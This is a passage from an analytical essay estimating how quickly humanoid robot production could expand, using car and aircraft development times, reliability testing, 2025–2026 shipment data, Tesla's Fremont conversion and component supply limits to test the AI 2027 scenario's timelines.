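Car companies have recently made most of these changes without superhuman AI. *What Renault's new EV reveals about the global auto industry* (Beardsley, 2026) reports that Renault developed its electric Twingo in 21 months, mostly in Shanghai. Olivier Laik, who runs Renault's small-car range, estimates that a normal programme would have taken 42. Much of that time would have gone on testing the car in different seasons, at different altitudes and in corrosive conditions. The engineers in Shanghai fixed problems as the tests revealed them, without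 waiting for a separate development phase. Renault's plant in Slovenia started assembling the production lines before the final prototypes were ready, according to TechSpot.

Much of Renault's time saving came from simulation. Autocar's *How Renault has made a new Twingo in 100 weeks* reports that Renault needs 53% fewer physical test models than before, which the company thinks has saved nearly a year. Its designers also have an AI tool that turns a sketch into a rough 3D model in seconds, a job that used to take a modelling team a day or two. The tool is several thousand times faster, but each use shortens the programme by only a day or two. Renault aimed to cut the development phase by 41% and the final phase, setting up production, by 26%. The smaller cut is what one would expect if the final phase involves more physical work.

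According to McKinsey's *Automotive product development*, China's new electric car companies take about 24 months to develop a car, while older companies elsewhere take 40 to 50. McKinsey estimates that better testing and development saves 9–11 months, separating the software from the hardware saves 3–10, and faster tooling saves 1–4. Companies speed up tooling by starting it earlier and by using polymer moulds for small batches of test parts. These estimates come from company announcements and interviews. The savings probably overlap, since all six that McKinsey lists add up to 18–35 months, but the gap between the two groups is only 16–26.

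Some of the Chinese companies' speed comes from testing less. TechSpot cites research by the consultancy AlixPartners showing that they drive about 600,000 km in durability tests, compared with about 3 million km for foreign brands. They sometimes launch a car before finishing the tests and correct the faults with software updates. Robot makers could also use updates to fix a clumsy walk, but a worn gear would need a physical repair.

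The fastest example is a redesign of an existing car. Reuters' *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla in the dust* describes how Chery adapted a car for European roads in October 2023. The company called engineers and suppliers to a test track at short notice, planned the changes over a weekend, and six weeks later was shipping cars with new steering, brakes and tyres. The engineer in charge thinks a Western company would have needed well over a year, which would make Chery at least eight times faster. Robot makers will need many such redesigns after their first production batches, and a fivefold speed-up looks quite plausible for those.

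Development times for entirely new models seem to be approaching a limit. Auto Express reports that Renault's sister brand Dacia plans to develop a car in 16 months. Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, says that moving from digital models to physical production still involves an "incompressible time" of about 12 months. That would limit the speed-up to a factor of four for a four-year programme and 1.75 for a 21-month programme. The factor of five is therefore much harder to achieve starting from today's fastest company than from a typical one.

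Papin's figure of 12 months could be beaten, because it describes what a good human organisation needs to produce a car, and a humanoid has smaller moulds and no crash tests. But in AI 2027's race ending, the whole interval between superintelligence and production of a million robots a month is also 12 months.

Present-day AI has sped up concept work much more than whole development programmes. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, described by Prawitz in *AI Halves Development Time—but China Remains Three Times Cheaper*, two-thirds of respondents at car companies said AI had significantly sped up their concept work, in some cases by more than half. AlixPartners says that AI-driven design and testing can cut up to eight months from a typical five-year programme, or about 13%.

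### First flights and finished aircraft

Aircraft records vary even more than car records, partly because companies measure the time to different milestones. *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025) reports that the defence company Anduril flew a new uncrewed fighter 556 days after starting development. Anduril credits a focus on the schedule, a simple design, and sharing its design files with the Air Force. According to Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A takes flight*, the maker of a rival drone says it built and flew its aircraft in "just over a year". The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver something the military can use.

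The 556 days end at the first flight, which is when flight testing begins. Boeing's T-7A training jet shows how long the remaining work can take. Boeing designed it digitally and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flew it three years after conceiving it. In Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021), a test manager said that digital engineering had made testing much quicker than on earlier aircraft. Boeing had also discovered early that the jet rocked from side to side at steep angles, and fixed this in software. But it found the problem by flying two real jets, so the example supports building prototypes early at least as much as simulation.

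The ejection system then caused years of delay. It didn't work as expected in tests, particularly with dummies the size of the smallest pilots, and Boeing had to redesign the seat. Military Times' *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (2026) reports that the Air Force approved the first production batch in April 2026, more than seven years after signing the contract, and hopes to start using the jet in 2027. Comoglio's *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (2026) dates the last rocket-sled test of the escape system to autumn 2026. Aviation Week's *T-7A Test Delays Continue, Production Decision Imminent* puts the end of development testing in late 2027, a year later than the Pentagon had expected.

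Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said in 2023 that people had "over-hyped" digital engineering. He estimated that it saves about 20% of time and money. He said models are reliable for small improvements to familiar designs, but radically new designs need at least as much real testing as before. He also warned that engineers who finish a design early tend to use the extra time to make more versions of it. This weakens the case that AI would reduce the number of iterations.

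A humanoid is probably more like Anduril's drone than Boeing's jet, because nobody sits in it and a company can afford to break dozens. Robot makers could also follow the GAO's advice to develop immature technologies separately. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast route started with immature technologies, which slowed them. Robot makers could use existing motors and grippers in a first factory robot and leave sensitive fingertips for a later version.

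### How many hours without a failure?

Reliability is the clearest case in which a company has to wait for physical results. Suppose robots break down at random, once every *m* hours on average. The chance that a fleet runs for a total of *T* robot-hours without a breakdown is e^(−*T*/*m*). To be 95% confident that the average is at least *m*, a company needs enough hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

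*T* = *m* × ln 20 ≈ 3*m*

If one robot breaks down during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7*m*. The table gives the calendar time for a test in which every robot runs day and night and none breaks down.

| Average time between failures to be shown | Robot-hours needed | 10 robots | 100 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
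| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 4 months | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 50,000 hours | 150,000 | 21 months | 2 months | 6 days |

The last row shows a realistic target for an industrial robot. Sickler (2019) notes in *The fake news about robots and their reliability* that manufacturers of conventional robot arms claim averages of 40,000 to 100,000 hours.

There is much less evidence about how reliable humanoids are. A Figure humanoid worked at a BMW plant for 1,250 hours over eleven months, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Even if it never broke down, that would only show that it averages at least about 420 hours between failures, or two and a half weeks of continuous work. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports 65,000 operating hours for Agility's Digit, but across several customers' sites, so the total doesn't show how long a single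 robot lasts.

The same article reports that AGIBOT's G2 worked on an electronics line for 140 hours in a row with a 99.9% success rate. The robot loads tablets into test machines at up to 310 an hour, according to a second article in IIoT World. At that speed, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about one mistake every three hours. A person nearby can easily deal with that, but in an unstaffed factory another robot would have to.

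A larger fleet finds random faults sooner, but not faults caused by slow wear. If 1,000 robots run for 30 hours each, they accumulate 30,000 robot-hours, but no joint has worked for more than 30 hours. A gear that always wears out after 3,000 hours would pass this test, then fail in all 1,000 robots at about the same time, after four months of continuous running. To find the fault by normal use, a company has to run at least one robot for those four months, however many others it has.

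Engineers shorten this wait with *accelerated life testing*, running a part under heavier loads, higher temperatures or faster cycles than it will face in use. A ball bearing's life is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so doubling the load cuts its life to about an eighth. Kokotajlo says a minimal robot worker might need to last only a year. At eight times the normal rate of wear, testing a part for the equivalent of a year's continuous use would take about six and a half weeks.

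But different parts age in different ways. Doubling the load doesn't make grease dry out eight times faster, and too much heat can melt a plastic part that would have lasted for years at normal temperatures. Engineers have to know which kind of damage will make a part fail before they can choose the right test, and for a new design they often learn this only when customers start returning robots.

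### Safety standards

Industrial robots must also meet safety standards, mainly ISO 10218, which covers robots and the workplaces around them. A related standard, ISO 13849, grades safety functions such as emergency stops by how often they may fail dangerously. A common requirement for robots is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million robot-hours, or four months with 1,000 robots. Engineers instead calculate the rate from each component's failure records and add backup circuits. AI could do much of this quickly, provided the components already have such records.

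A conventional robot arm usually stops safely when its power is cut, but a humanoid may fall on someone. Companies can avoid this risk by bolting the robot to a base, giving it wheels or keeping people out of its area. The special economic zones in AI 2027 would remove the paperwork, but robots could still fall on people. Keeping people away would be difficult in the first factories, because human workers directed by AI would do much of the assembly.

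### Learning more from each experiment

The best argument for a very short hardware programme is that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments, because it would learn more from each one. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has only a few months of practical experience in most professions by mid-2028. It makes up for this by having read every book, thinking hard about every decision and learning faster than any human, although some people briefly remain better at niche skills.

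A commenter on Forethought's note used rope bridges as an example. Modern engineers can build one that carries the required weight on their first attempt, because they understand the physics and can measure the materials. Ancient builders might have needed a thousand failed bridges to arrive at the same design. If superintelligence is as far ahead of today's engineers as they are of ancient builders, it could skip most of the prototypes that a human team would build.

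Davidson and Hadshar first guessed that superintelligence would learn about ten times as much from each experiment and each robot produced. They expected this to be a one-off gain, after which further progress would require as much additional experience as before. A commenter thought the advantage could keep growing, and asked whether a team of ten-year-olds making robots would stay only ten times behind Tesla. Davidson and Hadshar answered that the children might get stuck, unable to make robots that worked or were cheap to produce. They also conceded that AI might discover better ways of doing research, as people did with the scientific method, and could then be thousands of times ahead.

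The rope bridge example works because engineers already know the relevant physics. Boeing's engineers also knew a great deal about ejection seats and had excellent software, yet they needed years of tests to get theirs right. Kendall thought that if nobody has done something before, someone has to go and do it. A superintelligence would make better predictions than Boeing did, but it couldn't know the friction in a new gearbox more accurately than existing measurements allow.

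An AI could learn more from each durability test. An engineer who waits for a gear to break learns only how long it lasted. An AI could measure the gear's surface every hour, analyse the metal particles in the grease and estimate its remaining life after a few days. This works well if wear continues at a steady rate, but badly for cracks, which can grow unnoticed for a long time and then break a part suddenly.

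In his discussion with Cotra, Lee argues that physical constraints limit the pace. They discuss Waymo, whose self-driving cars basically work but which still needs years to expand because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time. Those delays come after the prototype, so getting the design right the first time would not remove them. The special economic zones are meant to remove the part of the delay that is institutional.

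AI 2027 suggests that Agent-5 thinks about 200 times faster than a person, so a century passes for it in six months. During a four-month wear test, it would have the equivalent of about 67 years to design the next three versions of the robot and plan the factory, but it would still have to wait the four months for the test result.

In the race ending, AI 2027 seems to leave about five months for designing the robots and obtaining the factories. That is enough time for one round of prototypes and an accelerated test of a robot built to last a year, if the test finds no serious faults. If the knee fails testing in the fourth month, the company can either delay production or make robots whose knees will need replacing. A government that fears losing an arms race might well choose to start production anyway, and would then need a large supply of spare parts.

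## Humanoid robot production in 2025 and 2026

Any fast increase in robot production would start from a small industry. Market researchers expect companies to ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026. In the race ending of AI 2027, factories make that many in less than two days by the end of 2028.

### Counting humanoids

The consultancy Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The three largest producers, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, were all Chinese, and UBTech shipped 1,000. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 installations that year, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026).

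Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives the lowest, from the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint's count, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than any of these firms counted worldwide.

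| Period | Who counted | World total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | about 16,000 | about 5,000 | about 4,300 |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | not given |
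| First half of 2026 | Chinese alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | not given | not given |

Companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot also sells half-size robots and robots on wheels. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, which concentrates on robots with legs, says the wheeled ones shouldn't count. Whether a robot has legs or wheels hardly matters for factory work, because the floor is flat and the robot does the work with its hands.

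Humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times as high as a year earlier according to Smart Analytics Global, about four times as high according to Counterpoint, and 5.3 times as high according to IDC.

According to Smart Analytics Global, Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of shipments. Tesla came fifth in Counterpoint's ranking for 2025, with just under 800 robots, but dropped out of the top five in the first half of 2026. If an arms race like the one in AI 2027 began now, China would have nearly all the companies that have made thousands of humanoids.

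### What buyers use them for

Most of these robots don't work in factories. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and collecting training data, and 19% into guiding people in public places. Another 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics, about 3,900 robots combined.

Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's figures also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes shows and public guides, so the two estimates may not conflict.

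Price probably isn't what stops factories from buying humanoids. Unitree's G1 starts at about $16,000, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), not far above the $10,000 that Todd expected only after a thousandfold increase in production. Factories would presumably buy many robots at that price if the robots could do a worker's job. Present output is therefore a poor guide to how many humanoids the industry could make if AI solved robot control. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped robots at more than three times its average rate for 2025, which suggests that producers can expand quickly when they find buyers.

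### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is the closest present-day test of turning a car factory into a robot factory. In late January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making Model S and Model X cars there and build its humanoid robot, Optimus, instead, according to 24 Канал's *Tesla разобрала свой автозавод во Фремонте* (2026). Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes a line designed for a million robots a year, and a second one in Texas with a long-term capacity of ten million.

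The last cars left Tesla's Model S and X line in May. Dnistran reports in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots* that Tesla then stripped out the line in 46 days. Workers removed the conveyors and industrial robots, and heavy machines broke up the concrete channels in the floor, according to *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X* (2026).

According to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 2 July, the new equipment includes a production line bought in Germany and dozens of smaller lines that make actuators, batteries and other components. The report says that the conversion took about four months, which can't be right if the work began when car production stopped in May. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), however, says that the company was still installing the lines.

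Tesla kept very little of the car line at Fremont, so the conversion mainly meant reusing the building. In the 1940s, American car companies' managers and engineers likewise contributed more to aircraft production than their old machines did.

On 21 October Tesla announced that production of its Optimus robot had begun. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company called these its first production-quality robots and said the plant was in an early ramp, but didn't say how many it had built. The only available figure, which Tesla hasn't confirmed, is in a Russian report, *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* (2026). It cites unnamed sources who put output at hundreds a week in the third quarter, ten times as many as in the second. If that is correct, Tesla would already be one of the world's largest producers, since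 AgiBot averaged about 370 a week in the first half of the year by Counterpoint's count.

On the October earnings call, Musk said that Tesla had installed most of the line but would need at least a year, possibly longer, to reach full production of about 20,000 robots a week, because parts of the design were still changing. One of Tesla's engineers called the hand one of the hardest problems and said the custom gears were not yet reliable enough (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Musk also wants to be sure that a robot won't wear out after a month.

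### Which plans slipped

Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) summarises Musk's October 2025 plan, which provides a baseline for measuring the delays.

| Date of plan | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Show the third version of Optimus in February or March 2026 | No meaningful public update on the robot by mid-July |
| October 2025 | Have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Tesla had installed most of it by October 2026 |
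| Mid-2026 | Start production in late July or August | Tesla announced the start on 21 October |
| Mid-2026 | Make tens or hundreds of thousands a year by the end of 2026 | Hundreds a week in the third quarter (unconfirmed), or roughly 10,000 to 50,000 a year |
| October 2026 | Reach 20,000 a week after at least a year | Not yet due |

Tesla installed the factory equipment close to schedule, although the robot was late. Its experience supports the view that a car company can equip a robot plant quickly but can't use the plant fully until it has finished the robot.

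The Fremont factory made its first production robots about five and a half months after its last cars. If it reaches 20,000 robots a week in October 2027, the earliest date consistent with Musk's estimate, that will be 17 months after the last cars and two years after the October 2025 plan. A fifth of those intervals is three and a half to five months, which would fit within the roughly half a year that AI 2027's race ending allows for the factory work. But Tesla would then be making about 87,000 robots a month, so making a million a month would take a dozen such lines.

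More recent statements don't suggest that Tesla will beat that date. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (December 2026) reports that Musk expects large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027. The Russian report had given summer 2027 as the date for mass production in Texas, where the frame of the main building was about 65% complete in mid-November.

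Tesla will keep the first Optimus robots in-house. It wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy", because it has no fleet of robots already collecting data. This training matters for the robot lag even if few outside customers ever buy this version, because superhuman AI researchers who arrived in 2028 might have far more physical data than researchers have today.

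### How many robots replace each car?

Tesla's plans are also relevant to whether a car plant could make nine robots in place of each car, as Todd's formula implies, or only about one, as Denain and Rivière's figures suggest.

According to its quarterly updates, Tesla made 53,900 cars other than the Model 3 and Model Y in 2025. That number includes the Cybertruck, which is made in Texas, so Fremont made fewer than 53,900 Model S and Model X cars. A million robots a year would be more than 18 times as many.

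This probably exaggerates the ratio, because sales of both models were low and the old line could presumably have made more. The million is also a design capacity, and Tesla warns in its updates that installed capacity is not the same as the production rate. But even a fifth of that capacity would be about four robots for each car made in 2025. If Tesla reaches that level of production, assuming one robot per car will look too pessimistic, at least for a plant with entirely new equipment.

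### Carmakers that use or build humanoids

Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's robot company Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla, and says both face the same problems with hands, durability and AI. Despite this progress, neither was among the five largest producers in the first half of 2026.

Other carmakers are trying out robots bought from suppliers. UBTech's Walker robots work in several car companies' plants. Counterpoint's figures imply that UBTech shipped about 970 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as Omdia counted for the whole of 2025. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's robots took part in more than 30,000 production cycles, according to La Opinión. If this is the 1,250-hour trial that Interesting Engineering described, the robots completed a cycle about every two and a half minutes. The trial provided useful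 experience, but one full-time worker would work that many hours in less than eight months.

### Forecasts compared with shipments

Market researchers have underestimated the industry. In July 2024 Omdia expected annual shipments to exceed 10,000 by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. Companies shipped more than 10,000 robots in 2025 and will almost certainly ship more than 38,000 in 2026.

Omdia now expects nearly 2.6 million humanoid robots a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AgiBot took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026). Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million by 2030. Both imply growth of about 70% a year, much slower than the present rate, and neither seems to assume that AI will take over robotics research.

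### The growth each scenario needs

Production would have to increase 240-fold (7.9 doublings) from 50,000 humanoids a year to reach the 12 million a year in AI 2027. Todd's figure of a billion a year is 20,000 times the present rate, or 14.3 doublings. About 7,800 robots a year go to factories and warehouses. Starting from that number, it would take 10.6 doublings to reach the AI 2027 figure and 17 to reach Todd's.

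The table starts from 50,000 a year in mid-2026 and assumes a constant growth rate.

| Growth each year | 12 million a year | A billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in the market forecasts | late 2036 | early 2045 |
| Twofold | mid-2034 | late 2040 |
| Fourfold, close to the recent rate | mid-2030 | 2033 |
| Ninefold | end of 2028 | around the end of 2030 |

The race ending therefore requires production to grow ninefold every year from now on. The slowdown ending's projection for mid-2028 requires more than 15-fold growth a year. Todd's estimate that car plants could be making a billion robots a year in under five years would require at least sevenfold annual growth if the five years began in mid-2026.

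In AI 2027, most of the increase in robot production comes after superintelligence, so growth isn't steady. If factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière suppose, output would have to double about every two months during 2028 to reach a million a month. Kokotajlo's guess of a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence would require output to double every month.

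If production grew fourfold each year, it would reach a million robots a month by mid-2030, even without superintelligence. That is close to the spring 2030 date implied by Kokotajlo's median forecast of April 2026. But growth usually slows as an industry gets larger, as it did for American combat aircraft in the 1940s. Counterpoint's forecast for all of 2026 already implies only a threefold increase, and at that rate production would reach a million a month in mid-2031.

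Superhuman AI researchers could raise these rates in two ways, by making robots useful enough that companies would want millions of them for their factories and by finishing designs that human engineers are still changing. The growth of 2025 and 2026 reflects neither effect, so it is a poor guide to the fastest possible expansion, though a better one to the likely starting point. Production is now eight doublings short of a million robots a month. At the recent rate, each extra year before superintelligence would complete two of those doublings, provided that suppliers could make enough parts.

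## Parts that could limit a fast increase in robot production

The car and electronics industries already make some of a humanoid's parts, such as battery cells and cameras, in enormous numbers. Other parts, mainly those in the joints, come from a small group of specialised suppliers. A robot plant needs all of these parts, so it stops when the scarcest one runs out.

### What goes into a humanoid

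Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* counts 28 to 44 actuators in a humanoid. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in its hands. McKinsey also estimates each group's share of the cost of parts.

| Parts | Share of cost | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | plenty of motors, but few makers of precise gears and screws |
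| Sensors | 10–20% | plenty of cameras, but few force and touch sensors |
| Computers and control electronics | 10–15% | plenty of chips, but no standard safety-certified controller |
| Frame | 5–10% | easy to expand once designs settle |
| Batteries | 5–10% | plenty, thanks to electric cars |

The parts for one robot now cost between $30,000 and $150,000. In *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger projects a cost of $11,000 for an advanced humanoid in 2035, including $4,000 for the actuators in its body.

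Most joints contain an electric motor that spins fast but weakly, and a gearbox that turns this into slow, strong movement. The motors nearly always use permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026), in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*, describe three common types of gearbox:

- A *strain-wave gear* has an oval plug that bends a thin, toothed steel cup against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. As the plug spins, the cup creeps round slowly. The gear is light and has almost no play, but the cup suffers from fatigue under continuous heavy loads.
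- A *planetary gear* has several small gears circling a central one, so they share the load. It is strong and efficient, but has more play.
- A *cycloidal gear* has a disc that rolls around off-centre inside a ring. It withstands shocks well, but vibrates at high speed and costs a lot to make.

Some robots have *planetary roller screws* in their legs instead. The motor turns a threaded shaft, and threaded rollers around it convert the rotation into a straight push or pull.

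Hands are the most expensive single item in Bezold and colleagues' cost model. The most sophisticated hands can make about 24 independent movements and cost more than $70,000. Roland Berger says that advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in volume use.

High-quality actuator parts can cost ten times as much as the cheapest ones. Bezold and colleagues consider the cheapest parts good enough for demonstrations but not for real work, so the low price of humanoids such as Unitree's $16,000 G1 doesn't show that the parts for a factory robot are cheap or plentiful.

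### Why some parts are slow to expand

Suppliers have little reason to build bigger factories yet. Orders for humanoid parts are too small to pay for dedicated production lines, and without those lines the parts stay too expensive for orders to grow. Roland Berger expects designs to settle around 2028–29 and says most second-tier suppliers, which sell parts to other suppliers, need at least one or two years to get from testing to mass production. Governments could quickly give suppliers a reason to expand by guaranteeing orders, as Britain and France did for American aircraft makers before Pearl Harbor.

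Equipment is a harder problem. The cup in a strain-wave gear has to bend with every turn of the motor and still mesh precisely. Making it takes dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and customers test each new supplier's gears for a long time before trusting them. The supply of high-precision grinding machines limits the production of roller screws. A company that wanted millions of screws would first have to wait for the machines, much as engine makers did in 1942.

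Force sensors that measure pushes and twists in every direction are slow to make because they need careful calibration, and manufacturers have automated little of that work. According to McKinsey, the car industry's experience is almost no help in making them. Touch sensors come mostly from start-ups and research groups, which haven't agreed on a standard design.

Magnets go through the longest chain of steps. A mine digs up ore and concentrates it, and a separation plant splits the concentrate into individual rare-earth oxides, which is difficult because they are chemically similar. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, then into alloy powder. A magnet factory presses the powder in a magnetic field, bakes it solid and cuts it to shape. Expanding one step does little to raise magnet output if the next step can't process the extra material.

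Onboard computers are less likely to limit production. Most humanoids use standard chips, often from Nvidia's Jetson series. The hard part is making dozens of actuators, the sensors and the safety systems work together. This is largely a software problem, so superhuman AI researchers should be good at solving it.

### How much more the world would have to make

The calculation multiplies the amount of each part in a robot by 12 million (a million robots a month) or by a billion, then divides the result by current world output of that part. The inputs are rough. *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that detailed supply data doesn't exist, partly because companies see no reason to publish their parts lists.

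Emerson Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, estimates that a humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kg of rare-earth magnets. At the midpoint of 3.25 kg, the magnets would include about 57 grams of dysprosium, which helps them withstand heat. Argus Media estimates 3.5 to 4 kg of magnets per humanoid.

Estimates of world magnet output differ by a factor of two. MarketPublishers' *The Global Rare Earth Magnets Market 2026-2036* puts demand at 385,000 tonnes in 2025, while IDTechEx doesn't expect production to pass 300,000 tonnes until about 2034. The research firm Adamas calculates in *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times current annual output. That implies current output of about 175,000 tonnes a year if each robot contains 3.25 kg of magnets. The table uses 300,000 tonnes, which fits Alden's figures for rare-earth sales.

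The only available estimate for gearboxes is Denain and Rivière's, which is that today's makers could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Nobody seems to publish world output of roller screws, so the table shows only how many screws the robots would need, assuming eight per robot.

A 10 kg battery made with today's cells would store about 2 kWh, enough to supply 1,000 watts for two hours or 500 watts for four. Current humanoids run for two to four hours. The estimate of world battery output used here includes only the batteries in the 21 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids sold in 2025. Those batteries held about 970 GWh in total, assuming 60 kWh for each fully electric car and 20 kWh for each hybrid.

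| Part | Amount per robot | World output a year | 12 million robots need | A billion robots need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | 3.25 kg | 300,000 tonnes | 13% of output | 11 times output |
| Dysprosium or its equivalent | 57 g | 4,700 tonnes | 15% of output | 12 times output |
| Gearboxes | 20–40 | enough for 500,000 robots | 24 times output | 2,000 times output |
| Roller screws | 8 (assumed) | unknown | 96 million screws | 8 billion screws |
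| Batteries | 2 kWh | 970 GWh (cars only) | 2.5% of output | twice output |

Using the lowest estimate of magnet output raises the magnet figures to 22% and 19 times. Making a million robots a month would still not exhaust the world's magnets or batteries, but it would exhaust the supply of gearboxes. Gearbox makers would have to double production about every two and a half months to raise output 24-fold within the 12 months that AI 2027's race ending allows.

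Robot makers could probably outbid other buyers for magnets. MarketPublishers values the world's magnets at about $19 billion, or roughly $50 a kilogram, so a robot's magnets cost about $160. If the price rose tenfold, the robot would cost about $1,400 more to make, an increase that matters far less for a machine that does a worker's job than for a washing machine.

Repairs would add to all of these figures. If hands last less than a year, a fleet of 12 million robots would need at least 24 million replacement hands a year.

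### Would a billion robots need ten times today's lithium?

One claim in online discussion of these production estimates is that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. The battery calculation suggests that this is too high. Even if electric cars used all the world's lithium, ten times as much would be enough for 9,700 GWh of batteries, or 9.7 kWh for each of a billion robots. A 9.7 kWh battery would weigh about 48 kg, more than half the weight of an 80 kg robot. Some lithium also goes into phones and grid storage, so each robot's battery would have to be even heavier to use that much lithium.

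The claim may come from confusing one billion robots with ten billion. Index.vn's *NdFeB magnets could become a bottleneck in mass production of humanoid robots* reports Adamas's estimates as 14 times current lithium production and 186 times current magnet production, and links both to making hundreds of millions of robots a year. Adamas's page gives the magnet figure for a total of 10 billion robots. If the lithium figure is for the same total, one billion robots would need about 1.4 times current annual lithium production.

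Replacing worn-out batteries could raise lithium demand considerably. A robot that works day and night and runs for three hours per charge goes through almost 3,000 charges a year. If each battery lasts 3,000 charges and each robot lasts three years, a robot will use about three batteries in its life. A steady output of a billion robots a year would then require about four times today's lithium production, less whatever recycling recovers. Factory robots that stay plugged in would avoid most of this wear.

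Lithium supply would hardly limit production of a million robots a month. Making a billion a year would require new lithium mines, but far fewer than the claim suggests.

### Who controls the supply

China dominates magnets more than any other part. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of sintered magnets, the strong type that motors use, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) analysis. In 2005 it made about half of those magnets.

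Japan is still ahead in precision gears, though its lead is shrinking. According to Humanoid.guide (2026), the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has 50% of the market for strain-wave gears, and Chinese companies, whose costs are 30–70% lower, have 42%. Another Japanese company, Nabtesco, has 65% of the market for RV gears, a heavy-duty type related to cycloidal gears.

In AI 2027, China and America race to build robots, so each might cut off the other's supply of the scarcest parts. China could lose access to Japanese gears and grinding machines, and America could lose access to Chinese magnets. America seems more vulnerable because Chinese companies already make many strain-wave gears, while almost nobody outside China makes magnets on a large scale.

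### China's export controls

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences* reports that exports fell sharply in April and May, and that some carmakers in other countries had to shut down part of their production. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages also affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

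China expanded its export controls much further in October, adding five more rare earths and requiring licences for the equipment other countries would need to build their own industry, including refining machinery and magnet furnaces. Foreign companies would also have needed China's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material.

In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended the October rules for a year. The April licensing stayed in force, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). China later introduced year-long general licences for individual customers, but only large Chinese rare-earth companies could apply for them. In the first half of 2026, Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data reported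 by 24 Канал.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's tariff truce with the United States expires the same day. Commenting on a similar extension for other minerals, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). That ban would matter in AI 2027, where the Pentagon gets priority for the robots.

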